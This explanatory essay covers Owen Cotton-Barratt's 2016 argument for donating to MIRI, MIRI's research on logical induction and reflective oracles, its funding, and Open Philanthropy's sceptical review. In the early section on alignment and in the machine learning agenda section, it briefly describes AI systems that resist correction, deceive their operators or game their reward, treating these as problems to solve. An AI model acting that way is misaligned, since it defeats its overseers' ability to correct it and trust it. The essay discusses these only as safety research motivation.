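# Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2016 case for donating to MIRI, and what MIRI did afterwards

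## MIRI and its research in late 2016

On 30 November 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt explained his annual donation in a post on the EA Forum. The online forum is for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Cotton-Barratt was giving to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, although its research agenda had not convinced him. He was a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large risks to humanity's future. In the *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter*, Bensinger (2016) recommended the post to potential donors who wanted an outside view.

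MIRI works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially those more capable than people, reliably do what people want. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The worry is that whatever objective programmers write down will be an imperfect stand-in for what they want. A system that pursues the stand-in very well then has an incentive to acquire resources, resist correction or deceive its operators, since these help with almost any objective. In its October 2016 appeal to effective altruists, MIRI added that smarter-than-human AI could be 15 years away or 150, and that progress would probably speed up close to human level and leave little time to change course.

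Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's entry on it. Much of its early effort went into advocacy, especially its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. By April 2013 it had taken its present name, passed the conference to another organisation and spun out its rationality courses, leaving research as its main work. MIRI (2013) said it had cut back on outreach because more of it might not add much, and because groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing the same work with more prestige. Within research it chose mathematics over forecasting and strategy, partly because mathematicians can take an interest in a clearly stated problem without being worried about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. MIRI continued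 to do some outreach, and in a question-and-answer thread in October 2016 it estimated that it did about six hours of research for every hour of outreach (MIRI, 2016).

### Agent foundations and the problem of logical uncertainty

MIRI set out its mathematical programme in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (December 2014) and renamed it "Agent Foundations" in July 2016. The programme is about how an idealised reasoner should form beliefs and choose what to do when it is itself part of the world it reasons about.

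Soares and Fallenstein defended this abstract starting point by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a program searches a tree of all possible continuations by backtracking. The full tree is far too large to build, but it defines what chess programmers' shortcuts approximate, and without it they could hardly justify confidence in any shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence before anybody built a system that could do great harm. They thought testing would not be enough, because a system more intelligent than its testers may find strategies they never imagined.

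One of the problems on their list was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory deals well with facts that people haven't yet observed, such as the result of a coin toss. But someone who doesn't know the 87,653rd digit of π has nothing left to observe and lacks only the time to calculate it. Until they calculate it, a sensible probability that it is a 7 is 10%.

Standard probability theory rules that answer out, for a reason that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, lay out briefly. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the statement that the digit is a 7, and suppose that φ is in fact true. A mathematical truth follows from any statement at all, including 1 + 1 = 2. So

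Pr(φ) ≥ Pr(1 + 1 = 2) = 1,

and a reasoner who obeys the law must already be certain of the digit. The theory in effect describes someone who has worked out every consequence of everything they know.

No physical machine is in that position. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a ball dropping into a box that has two exits and a Rube Goldberg contraption inside. Someone could know every lever in the box and still be unable to say which exit the ball will take. An AI system faces the same difficulty whenever it predicts the effects of a plan or the output of a program, so they wanted a theory of how to make such predictions well.

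By early 2016 MIRI had two partial answers, each a different kind of algorithm. One picked up logical relations, such as the fact that a program cannot output both 3 and 4. The other picked up statistical regularities, such as the frequency of 7s among the digits of π. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the simple methods for the first job seemed incompatible with the simple methods for the second. Scott Garrabrant, who had joined MIRI in December 2015, found logical induction while trying to do both at once.

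### How logical induction works

The setup resembles a stock market with one share for every mathematical sentence. Each share pays one dollar if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices, so a probability of 50% means that anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves theorems one after another, and the reasoner has to set prices long before most of the proofs arrive.

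The traders in this market are computer programs that read each day's prices and place orders. They must run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short version of the work, calls a market a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader exploits the market by making unlimited profits at limited risk. More exactly, it does so if the possible values of its holdings have a fixed lower bound but no upper bound over time, where the possible values on each day are those under every assignment of true and false that the theorems proved so far permit.

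The digits of π show what this condition achieves. If the market kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents as n grew, a trader could sell one share in each such sentence, pay out a dollar about one time in ten, and gain 40 cents a share on average. As long as it waited for old bets to settle before placing new ones, its profits would grow without bound while its risk stayed limited. Traders can't exploit a logical inductor this way, so if no fast program can predict the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents. If a fast program could predict them, some trader would run it, and the prices would have to follow the pattern. MIRI's announcement gives another example, a mathematician like Ramanujan whose conjectures are hard to prove but keep turning out to be true. The prices of the later conjectures rise well before anyone can check them.

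Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computer can calculate such prices. Roughly, their algorithm admits more traders over time, caps each trader's losses, and pools the traders into one imaginary firm. Each day it searches for prices at which the firm's combined orders can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The idea comes from an old argument for probability theory, that a rational person's beliefs should not let a bookmaker sell them a set of bets that is sure to lose. Logical induction protects only against bookmakers with limited computing power, which a limited reasoner can achieve.

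The prices are also reasonable for sentences about the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". Traders could profit by buying if the price were clearly below 50 cents, since the sentence would be true, and by selling if it were clearly above, since the sentence would be false. The price therefore stays extremely close to 50 cents, and no efficient method can predict which side it will fall on. Self-reference of this kind had long obstructed another part of the agenda, Vingean reflection, which concerns how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reports that the institute had planned to give that topic less attention in 2016 but made modest-to-strong progress on it with the new tool.

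None of this was usable software. Garrabrant and colleagues described their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources, does not select which questions to work on, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The result was highly regarded as theory. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had named five open problems in 2015 and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any one of them within five years. In MIRI's October 2016 thread, he credited logical induction with serious progress on two, perhaps three. Soares was not a neutral judge, but *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) still calls the result the "crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature". MIRI's outside reviewers had doubts about its value for making AI safe.

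### The machine learning agenda

In July 2016 MIRI's *New paper* announced a second agenda, which was to take about half of the institute's research time. The existing agenda, agent foundations, assumed little about when advanced AI would come or how it would work. The new one, led by Jessica Taylor, was for the case in which advanced AI comes fairly soon and develops from machine learning, the methods by which programs learn their behaviour from data.

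*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, begins with a team that asks a powerful system for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. The team would welcome a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not one to cover the land with robotic laboratories that work fast and damage the biosphere. Getting the first kind of plan and not the second is difficult because it is hard to write down the right objective, and hard to keep a system from doing harm when the objective is slightly wrong.

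Eight research topics follow from this, three of them concerned with keeping people involved in a system's decisions. One is how to build a classifier that detects gaps in its training data and refers the question to a person. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable in which the US army trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did very well until researchers noticed that every Soviet tank in the photographs stood in sunshine, and that the network had sorted the pictures by brightness. A safer classifier would have detected that its training data contained no Soviet tanks under cloud, and referred the question to a person. The other two topics are how to train systems to imitate people at complicated tasks, and to act in ways that help a human overseer judge their work.

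The remaining five topics are for systems that act without supervision. MIRI's announcement gives the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and must decide whether to cook the cat. It could stop and ask whether cats are food, as the classifier above would. Or it could use a "conservative" concept of food that leaves out anything unusual, because it is better for a kitchen robot to recognise too few things as food than too many. The other four topics are measures of side effects, goals that refer to the world and not just to the system's sensors, systems that stop once they have achieved a goal well enough, and ways to remove the incentive to deceive operators.

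At the end of 2016, MIRI's new machine learning agenda was still mostly a list of questions. In its review of the year, MIRI rated its progress as "sizable" on logical uncertainty, but only "limited" on error tolerance and "weak-to-modest" on value specification, the two areas the new agenda fell under. It attributed the shortfall partly to the work being preliminary and partly to the months its researchers had spent writing up results and proposals. People who donated that winter were therefore supporting an organization with a record in agent foundations but little more than a plan for its machine learning work.

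### The fundraiser and the value of one more donation

MIRI (2016) reported seven technical research staff and a 2016 budget of about $1.75 million, up from $1.65 million in 2015. It hoped to grow eventually to between 13 and 17 researchers. Its only fundraiser of 2016 ran from 16 September to 31 October with a goal of $750,000. MIRI reported that 251 donors gave $589,248, about $160,000 short of the goal.

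MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) put its income for the year at $1.73 million as of November, too little to cover the year's expenses. That figure included $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had made the grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. Donors closed the gap in November and December, and MIRI had reached its goal by 22 December. Its income for the whole of 2016 was $2,285,200, 44% more than the year before. Cotton-Barratt published his post after the fundraiser had missed its target but before all the money to make up the difference had arrived.

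An organisation is funding-constrained if more money would quickly produce more work. MIRI described itself this way that autumn. It had more candidates for three-month trials than it could afford to try, and an extra $75,000 a year would probably have allowed one more trial over the next 18 months. An organisation is talent-constrained if it cannot find suitable people even when it has the money. This had also happened to MIRI, which had won a separate $75,000 grant for a project with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell on AI systems that accept correction. The project never went ahead because nobody could fill the research post in time.

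The distinction matters to a donor because the value of a marginal donation is what the next sum given adds to what would happen anyway. An organisation's past achievements are only indirect evidence of that, since one doing excellent work may have less use for another $10,000 than one doing middling work that could spend it immediately on a researcher's salary. The value of the next dollar also changes as money comes in. MIRI expected that fundraiser income beyond $1.25 million would hardly alter its plans for 2017, and it expected to run at most three to five trials however much it raised.

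"What would happen anyway" includes what other donors do. They filled the $160,000 gap within weeks, so a gift made on 30 November may have done more to help MIRI grow than to protect its existing plans. Even after reaching its goal, MIRI said that funding limited the number of researchers it could try out. In its review of the year, MIRI suggested that public recommendations, including Cotton-Barratt's, had possibly influenced some of the people who gave in December.

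## Cotton-Barratt's argument for giving

In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) wrote that he had never given to MIRI before because he thought its approach to AI safety was somewhat less than ideal. His opinion of the approach had since risen a little ("actually not much", he added), MIRI was putting more emphasis on explaining its work, and the field around it had grown a great deal.

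He changed his mind mainly because the field had grown. Two or three years earlier, he had thought it important to connect AI safety with mainstream AI research and to build an academic field that many researchers would want to join. MIRI was badly suited to that job, and its abstract work seemed less urgent, though it might matter eventually. By late 2016 other people were building the field, so this objection to MIRI was much weaker.

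### The growth of the field

Cotton-Barratt gave four examples. The first was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, a research agenda that ordinary machine learning researchers could take up. Its problems include reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing the job, and safe exploration, where a system must try new things without causing damage. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and four of them were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, as MIRI (2016) mentioned when announcing its own grant from that funder.

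He also pointed to grants from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit. It had chosen 37 teams, including one from MIRI, to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, as Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. Finally, Cotton-Barratt noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI were building teams of safety researchers.

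Those company teams were still tiny. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had only just arrived, and OpenAI had about one, compared with MIRI's seven. But by rough estimates, spending across the field had risen from $1.75 million in 2014 to about $6.6 million in 2016, and MIRI's share had fallen from around half to 27%. The forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million, so MIRI would have had to increase its budget by 60% to keep its share.

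### A portfolio of research agendas

MIRI's agenda had not convinced Cotton-Barratt a few years earlier and still did not, but he was "not convinced by any agenda". He therefore wanted a portfolio of different agendas, each aimed at building a solid foundation for later researchers, with less emphasis on short-term technical results. As newer agendas grew, MIRI's share of the total looked likely to be much smaller than in the past, so he thought adding to it had become relatively more valuable.

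This is an argument from diminishing returns. If two agendas are equally promising, and each doubling of effort on either one adds the same amount of progress, then one more researcher adds about four times as much to an agenda with ten people as to one with forty.

The word "relatively" limits the comparison to other groups in MIRI's field. If returns diminish, those groups' growth lowers the value of the next dollar given to them, which makes MIRI look better by comparison even though MIRI itself had not shrunk. Their growth does not make MIRI look better than a charity in another field.

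The argument also depended on Cotton-Barratt's forecast that approaches based on machine learning would take up a very large share of AI safety work. In a comment under his post, he said he wasn't sure that MIRI's approach was underrepresented at the time, but he wanted to push back a little in advance. In February 2017, AI Impacts still counted MIRI's agenda as the largest coherent research project in AI safety, and suggested that diversity called for more work on *Concrete Problems* and other agendas.

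Some research agendas are neglected because they are bad, so Cotton-Barratt also needed a reason to think that the problems MIRI worked on mattered. He agreed with those Open Philanthropy advisers who thought that solving them could be beneficial. He based this on several conversations with MIRI researchers over about three years and on reading a fraction of their published work. He also thought MIRI had become "significantly better" at communicating, which he considered crucial if others were to build on its foundations. In the comments, though, he still suspected that it put too little effort into communication.

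### Money and labour

Cotton-Barratt thought the newer work in AI safety was limited much more by talent than by funding. MIRI, by contrast, had been developing a supply of potential researchers and had recently missed its fundraising target, so he thought more money would probably lead to more work within a year. He called this a "significant-but-not-overwhelming" point in MIRI's favour, worth perhaps "a factor of between 5 and 20" when allocating money as compared with allocating labour, though he said he was pretty uncertain about the number.

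That sentence is terse, and he gave no calculation to go with it. An illustration with invented values shows one way to understand it. Let *k* be the amount of extra work that a dollar buys at MIRI, divided by the amount it buys at a talent-constrained group. Let *v* be the value of an hour's work at MIRI, divided by the value of an hour's work at the other group. Then

value of a dollar at MIRI ÷ value of a dollar at the other group = *k* × *v*.

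Suppose *k* is 10, so a dollar buys ten times as much extra work at MIRI, but each hour of that work is worth only a fifth as much. The dollar then does twice as much good at MIRI, since 10 × 1/5 = 2. If *k* is 5 instead, the dollar does equal good at either group, and if *k* is 20, it does four times as much good at MIRI. At 20, the top of Cotton-Barratt's range, a donor should prefer MIRI as long as an hour of its work is worth more than a twentieth of an hour elsewhere.

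For a researcher choosing where to work, *k* is irrelevant. An hour of their time is an hour of work at either place, so if an hour of work at MIRI is worth a fifth as much, they would do five times as much good at the other group. Someone could therefore give money to MIRI and still advise a talented machine learning student to join DeepMind. MIRI's shortage of money strengthens that advice, because a new recruit there might take a salary that would otherwise have gone to another good candidate.

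The value of *k* may have been very large for OpenAI, which had a reported $1 billion in pledges, since a small donor could hardly affect what it spent on safety. The case for a large *k* is weaker for universities. Russell estimated that, with full funding, the Berkeley centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy, whose grant averaged $1.1 million a year, knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial support soon. The Future of Life Institute had nearly 300 applicants for its 37 grants. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but academic safety research could evidently have used more money. MIRI could absorb only so many new people at once, so any advantage it had applied to the next few salaries and would have faded with larger sums.

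### Framing a problem as an achievement

Cotton-Barratt rated MIRI's past work more highly than Open Philanthropy did, partly because he cared about theory-building. He thought it was important to frame problems in technical terms, and noted that once somebody has done this, the solutions are sometimes not technically hard. He was impressed, for example, by a paper that gave "a theoretical foundation for classical game theory".

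This is almost certainly *Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Classical Game Theory* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015). Cotton-Barratt remarked that Open Philanthropy's review had left the paper out, perhaps because one of its authors was a technical adviser to the funder. Christiano was an adviser, and Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured MIRI's newer staff, partly because older work might include collaborations with him.

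The problem Fallenstein and colleagues worked on appears in the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are computer programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If the first is going to play heads, the second can predict this and play tails. But the first can predict that, so it will play tails instead. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. The programs can't work out what to play by running each other's code either, because each would be simulating a program that was simulating it, and neither would finish.

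Game theorists usually avoid the regress by letting players randomise. If both play heads half the time, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. But setting up the game requires a list of the players, which treats them as a special kind of object. Real players are ordinary parts of the world, like rocks and clouds, and Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a theory in which an agent could treat them that way.

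They imagined an oracle, a device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than *p*?" M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*.

The oracle avoids the contradiction because it can sometimes answer at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

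In matching pennies, each player uses the oracle to find out which move has the higher expected payoff, and plays that move. Let *a* be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and *b* the probability that the second does.

- If *b* is above 1/2, the first player does better with heads, so *a* = 1. The second player then does better with tails, so *b* = 0, a contradiction.
- If *b* is below 1/2, the first player chooses tails, so *a* = 0. The second then chooses heads, so *b* = 1, another contradiction.

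So *b* must be exactly 1/2, and the same reasoning gives *a* = 1/2. This is the Nash equilibrium. Neither player has a coin to flip, so the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists, that players who consult it in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium of a game there is an oracle that leads to it. Once the definitions are in place, the proof about equilibria takes only a few lines, and the existence proof adapts a fixed-point theorem from 1952. The paper suits Cotton-Barratt's point well because the hard part was defining an oracle that could answer questions about programs that use it.

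Other theorists have since used that definition. In 1993 the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer posed the "grain of truth" problem. Players who learn about each other need to start with beliefs that give some probability to what the others will really do. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategy for a player who is unsure which of those strategies the others are using. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solved the problem with reflective oracles and credited the 2015 paper with laying the groundwork. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google, 2025) called reflective oracles a "landmark mathematical construction" and used them in a theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings.

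The later work is not entirely independent, since Jessica Taylor co-wrote both the 2015 paper and the solution by Wyeth and colleagues, and Marcus Hutter co-wrote both 2025 papers. It is still good evidence that the framing was fruitful as theory. The framing's value for AI safety is harder to judge. A real computer can only approximate a reflective oracle, with no indication of how close the approximation is, and no one in this line of work has used reflective oracles to make an existing AI system safer.

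### How he might be wrong

Cotton-Barratt listed several ways his decision might be a mistake. One was that the money might do more good elsewhere. Within technical AI safety, he was fairly happy to prefer MIRI to anything else he knew of. He would have liked more people to work on Christiano's agenda, but knew no way to fund that directly. He also considered 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran reasoning workshops, because both might bring more talent into the field. But he thought the field also lacked really solid agendas, and that MIRI might be well placed to develop them.

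That reply fits poorly with the rest of his case. If a shortage of people was holding back most of AI safety, paying to recruit and train more looks like an obvious use of money. He could answer that new recruits need something worthwhile to work on, but he didn't try to estimate which shortage was worse.

He also allowed that a different field might be the better choice after the recent influx of money into AI safety. He thought research on how to set priorities was extremely important, and considered supporting it through the Centre for Effective Altruism. But he had not compared the two options, because he wanted to stop giving to organisations he worked with closely. He worried about a conflict of interest, and kept to this decision even though he could have saved tax by taking a lower salary from the centre instead of donating. He disclosed that he knew several MIRI staff personally.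 He did not say how much he was giving, but he offered to swap donations with someone who had planned to support the centre. He estimated that they could split a tax benefit of a few hundred dollars, which suggests a fairly modest gift.

Another worry was that MIRI might hire people who would otherwise have done more important safety work, and put them on a suboptimal agenda. Cotton-Barratt replied that MIRI's researchers often had a different background from the one that machine learning agendas required. Open Philanthropy had a similar impression, that MIRI generally did not draw people away from places where they would do more good. This is plausible for the logicians and mathematicians working on agent foundations, but less so for the people MIRI needed for its new machine learning agenda, who could have been useful to DeepMind or OpenAI.

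Finally, Cotton-Barratt considered the objection that a donor who wanted MIRI to change might do better to withhold money, since a missed fundraising target could make its leaders reconsider. He answered that MIRI was already moving in a direction he endorsed, and that withholding funds was a "fairly non-cooperative" way to exert pressure. He preferred to give the money and tell MIRI his concerns. For a small donor this was probably more effective, since MIRI's leaders could not have guessed why one person among hundreds had not donated.

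### Humility, security mindset and long-term work

One of Cotton-Barratt's lesser reasons for giving was humility about his own judgement. He did not always feel the full force of the intuitions behind MIRI's choices, even after moderately detailed conversations with its researchers. He took their failure to convey these intuitions as evidence against them, because natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain. But he had once believed that decision theory was pretty irrelevant to AI safety, and it took people at MIRI more than a year of repeated attempts to convey why it mattered.

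He concluded that in at least some cases they had correct intuitions about something important before they could communicate them. One such case doesn't support much more than that. People remember the ideas that someone eventually explained well, but when nobody has managed to explain an idea, an outsider can't easily tell whether it is wrong or just needs more time.

He also liked that MIRI encouraged what it called a "security mindset", roughly the habit of asking how a system could fail before trusting it to work. Cotton-Barratt was less convinced than MIRI that this was crucial, compared with, for example, an engineer's way of thinking. But he feared it would be underrepresented in a much larger field. He thought research groups share their culture best by exchanging staff, so a larger MIRI could spread this perspective over the next few years.

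His remaining reason was that long-term work tends to be underfunded. He expected demand for solutions to immediate safety problems to grow as AI systems became more powerful. Some of those solutions would also help with long-term problems, but the incentives would favour whatever was useful soon, so charitable money might have more influence over the long term. He limited this argument to money. He saw important reasons to put extra work into scenarios in which advanced AI comes early, but thought researchers could do more about that than funders, for instance by working on short-term problems with their long-term implications in mind.

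### Hoskin's criticism

In December 2016 Ben Hoskin compared AI risk organisations for donors, and complained that Cotton-Barratt's post contained "relatively little evaluation of alternatives to MIRI". Hoskin added that Cotton-Barratt worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and could not properly donate to it, so donors could learn little from his choice about which of the two institutes was better.

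The criticism is largely fair. Cotton-Barratt did name alternatives, and he compared MIRI with most of the field when he made his claim about talent constraints. But he gave each alternative only a sentence or two, without describing its budget or what it had produced, and he did not discuss his own institute as a place to give. He also treated the talent-constrained groups alike, although a donation might have made much more difference to a university team than to OpenAI. A reader who accepted his whole argument would have a reason to prefer MIRI to the typical safety group, but would still have to check whether a particular group was a better choice.

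Hoskin surveyed about a dozen organisations and many of their papers from that year, and reached a similar decision. Hoskin had doubts about MIRI's machine learning agenda, which mainstream researchers seemed able to take on, but believed nobody else would do the institute's more theoretical work if MIRI stopped. Hoskin chose to give to both institutes, with somewhat more going to MIRI. MIRI recommended this survey to its donors as well.

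## The sceptical view and the dispute over MIRI's research

Nearly three months before Cotton-Barratt's post, Open Philanthropy published a much more sceptical assessment of MIRI. Cotton-Barratt somewhat agreed with Open Philanthropy's perspective but thought it had underrated MIRI's progress, and much of the discussion under his post was about whether he was right.

### How Open Philanthropy reviewed the research

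MIRI's work fell outside any established academic field, so few people were clearly qualified to judge it. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months, and all five were in agent foundations. Four were about logical uncertainty, including the then unpublished work on logical induction, and one was about how a system can reason reliably about itself.

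Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions. MIRI had reason to expect a sympathetic panel, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before and all four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

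Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that agent foundations had little potential to reduce AI risks compared with other research it might fund. The second conclusion was tentative, because some advisers thought a version of the agenda could be valuable if researchers pursued it effectively. But there was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

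### The reviewers' objections

The reviewers judged the quality of the mathematics separately from its relevance to safety. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), they responded best to a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about a program that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Gödel showed that a consistent and sufficiently strong logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply rely on whatever its successor proves in the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar showed that a program can still verify a successor that can verify its own successor, for a limited number of generations. The limit depends on how many extremely large sets, nested inside each other, one assumes to exist.

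The outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. But both advisers who read the paper doubted that it addressed a real obstacle. They expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb or trained judgement rather than proofs, and thought people would have to test how reliable these were.

The other two papers gave partial answers to logical uncertainty that predated logical induction. *Inductive Coherence* describes a procedure that keeps revising its probabilities for mathematical statements so that they eventually respect certain logical relations between the statements. An outside reviewer saw no reason why these relations were the right ones to care about. The procedure was also extremely slow, because its running time grows doubly exponentially. If it needed 2^(2^*n*) operations to reach step *n*, step 5 would take about 4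 billion and step 6 about 18 billion billion. A reasoner that had to stop early probably couldn't tell how far its estimate was from the final one.

One adviser's more basic objection was that a system that misses a pattern can be perfectly safe if it is suitably uncertain, whereas one that satisfies inductive coherence might be certain of something false today, provided it would correct the mistake with more computing time. The adviser preferred work like the fix for Q-learning, a popular method of training programs by trial and error. Researchers had found that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good situations are, and had developed a version that corrects this.

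The third paper, on predicting computations whose results arrive after ever longer delays, did worst. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another found gaps in the proof and thought it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises only because computing power is limited.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed that neither paper on logical uncertainty was compelling alone, and said they were interesting because their methods conflicted. He did not accept that rules of thumb make the theory irrelevant, because if they approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work either. He wasn't worried about slowness, because the existing ideal theories of induction cannot run on any computer. He thought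 research like the repair of Q-learning was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI. These are good reasons to study idealised reasoning, but they don't show that inductive coherence was a useful property for making a system safe.

### Why the grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations. It could see a case for any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the sum that best signalled its attitude.

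Much of Open Philanthropy's case for funding MIRI at all had little to do with the papers. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of aligning AI with human values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and had helped other useful people and projects get started. It was also unusually pessimistic about standard safety methods, and Open Philanthropy thought somebody in the field should concentrate on how those methods could fail. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

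Open Philanthropy was unsure of its technical verdict too. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. But Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, and it was concerned that only one MIRI researcher, Jessica Taylor, had much practical experience of machine learning.

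The people behind this assessment still gave individual donors much the same advice as Cotton-Barratt did. In Open Philanthropy's staff suggestions for donors that year, Dewey listed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Nick Beckstead, who had led the grant investigation, preferred MIRI because he thought it had the larger funding gap. Dewey advised donors not to treat the size of Open Philanthropy's grant as decisive evidence.

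### What the review could not measure

Open Philanthropy's preference for papers by newer staff was sensible for a funder that wanted to know what the next recruit would add, but it made the sample a poor guide to MIRI's best work. No outside reviewer saw logical induction, which MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing a presentation. Open Philanthropy also chose not to review a paper that used reflective oracles to solve a version of the grain of truth problem, although Soares thought outside reviewers were more likely to approve of it than of anything in the sample.

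Soares had sent Beckstead his predictions in advance. For the paper on delays, he gave an 8% chance that an outside reviewer would call it good, 57% "meh" and 35% bad. MIRI (2016) reported that the reviews were "generally negative" and mostly in line with these forecasts. One exception was the Fallenstein and Kumar paper, which impressed its one outside reviewer after Soares had given it only a 10% chance of a good review. Soares had also said he would be quite surprised by serious technical flaws, but one reviewer reported several in the paper on delays, and Taylor had to post clarifications.

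The forecasts show that MIRI did not invent its explanation after reading bad reviews, but they are not evidence that the research was good, because reviewers would also be unimpressed by mediocre research.

Gregory Lewis, a sceptical commenter, pressed Soares on this in the comments on Soares's *MIRI update and fundraising case* (2016). Soares explained that MIRI had put forward the conflict between the two approaches to logical uncertainty as a single result, and that the papers were poorly suited to separate review. Lewis found this mistake surprising, since the technical quality of MIRI's work was one of the main things people doubted. If Dewey remained unconvinced after 100 hours, Lewis wrote, blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". Soares accepted part of the blame, saying he had answered Dewey's questions poorly until late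 in the process.

### The unsupervised graduate student

Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' impression by comparing all the reviewed work to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Cotton-Barratt called this sentence "bemusingly unfair". He found it plausible that some of the most talented mathematics PhD students at Oxford would produce as much, but thought the wording suggested a much lower standard. He also thought the mention of supervision was confused, because it is easier to make quick progress in an established field than in one whose foundations are still missing. Even Lewis found the comparison harsh, given how Open Philanthropy had selected the papers.

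When a reader suggested in the comments that Open Philanthropy had been counting papers, Steinhardt, one of the reviewers, replied that this was definitely not their process. Cotton-Barratt took some of the blame because his post had mentioned papers written as a possible measure, and he removed the phrase. He then suggested that the reviewers had assessed something like the difficulty of MIRI's theorems. He thought this was a reasonable indication of the researchers' ability, but he cared more about their theory-building.

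Steinhardt answered by quoting the outside reviews, including a complaint that nobody had explained why the properties in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones. Another objection was to the whole setting of the paper on delays. A system predicting only one kind of computation will eventually see enough results for the delays not to matter, while a system predicting several kinds needs some information about which kind it is facing, and the paper provided none. These criticisms concern the framing, so a cleverer proof would not have answered them. Steinhardt added that nobody can judge a definition without considering what theory it makes possible.

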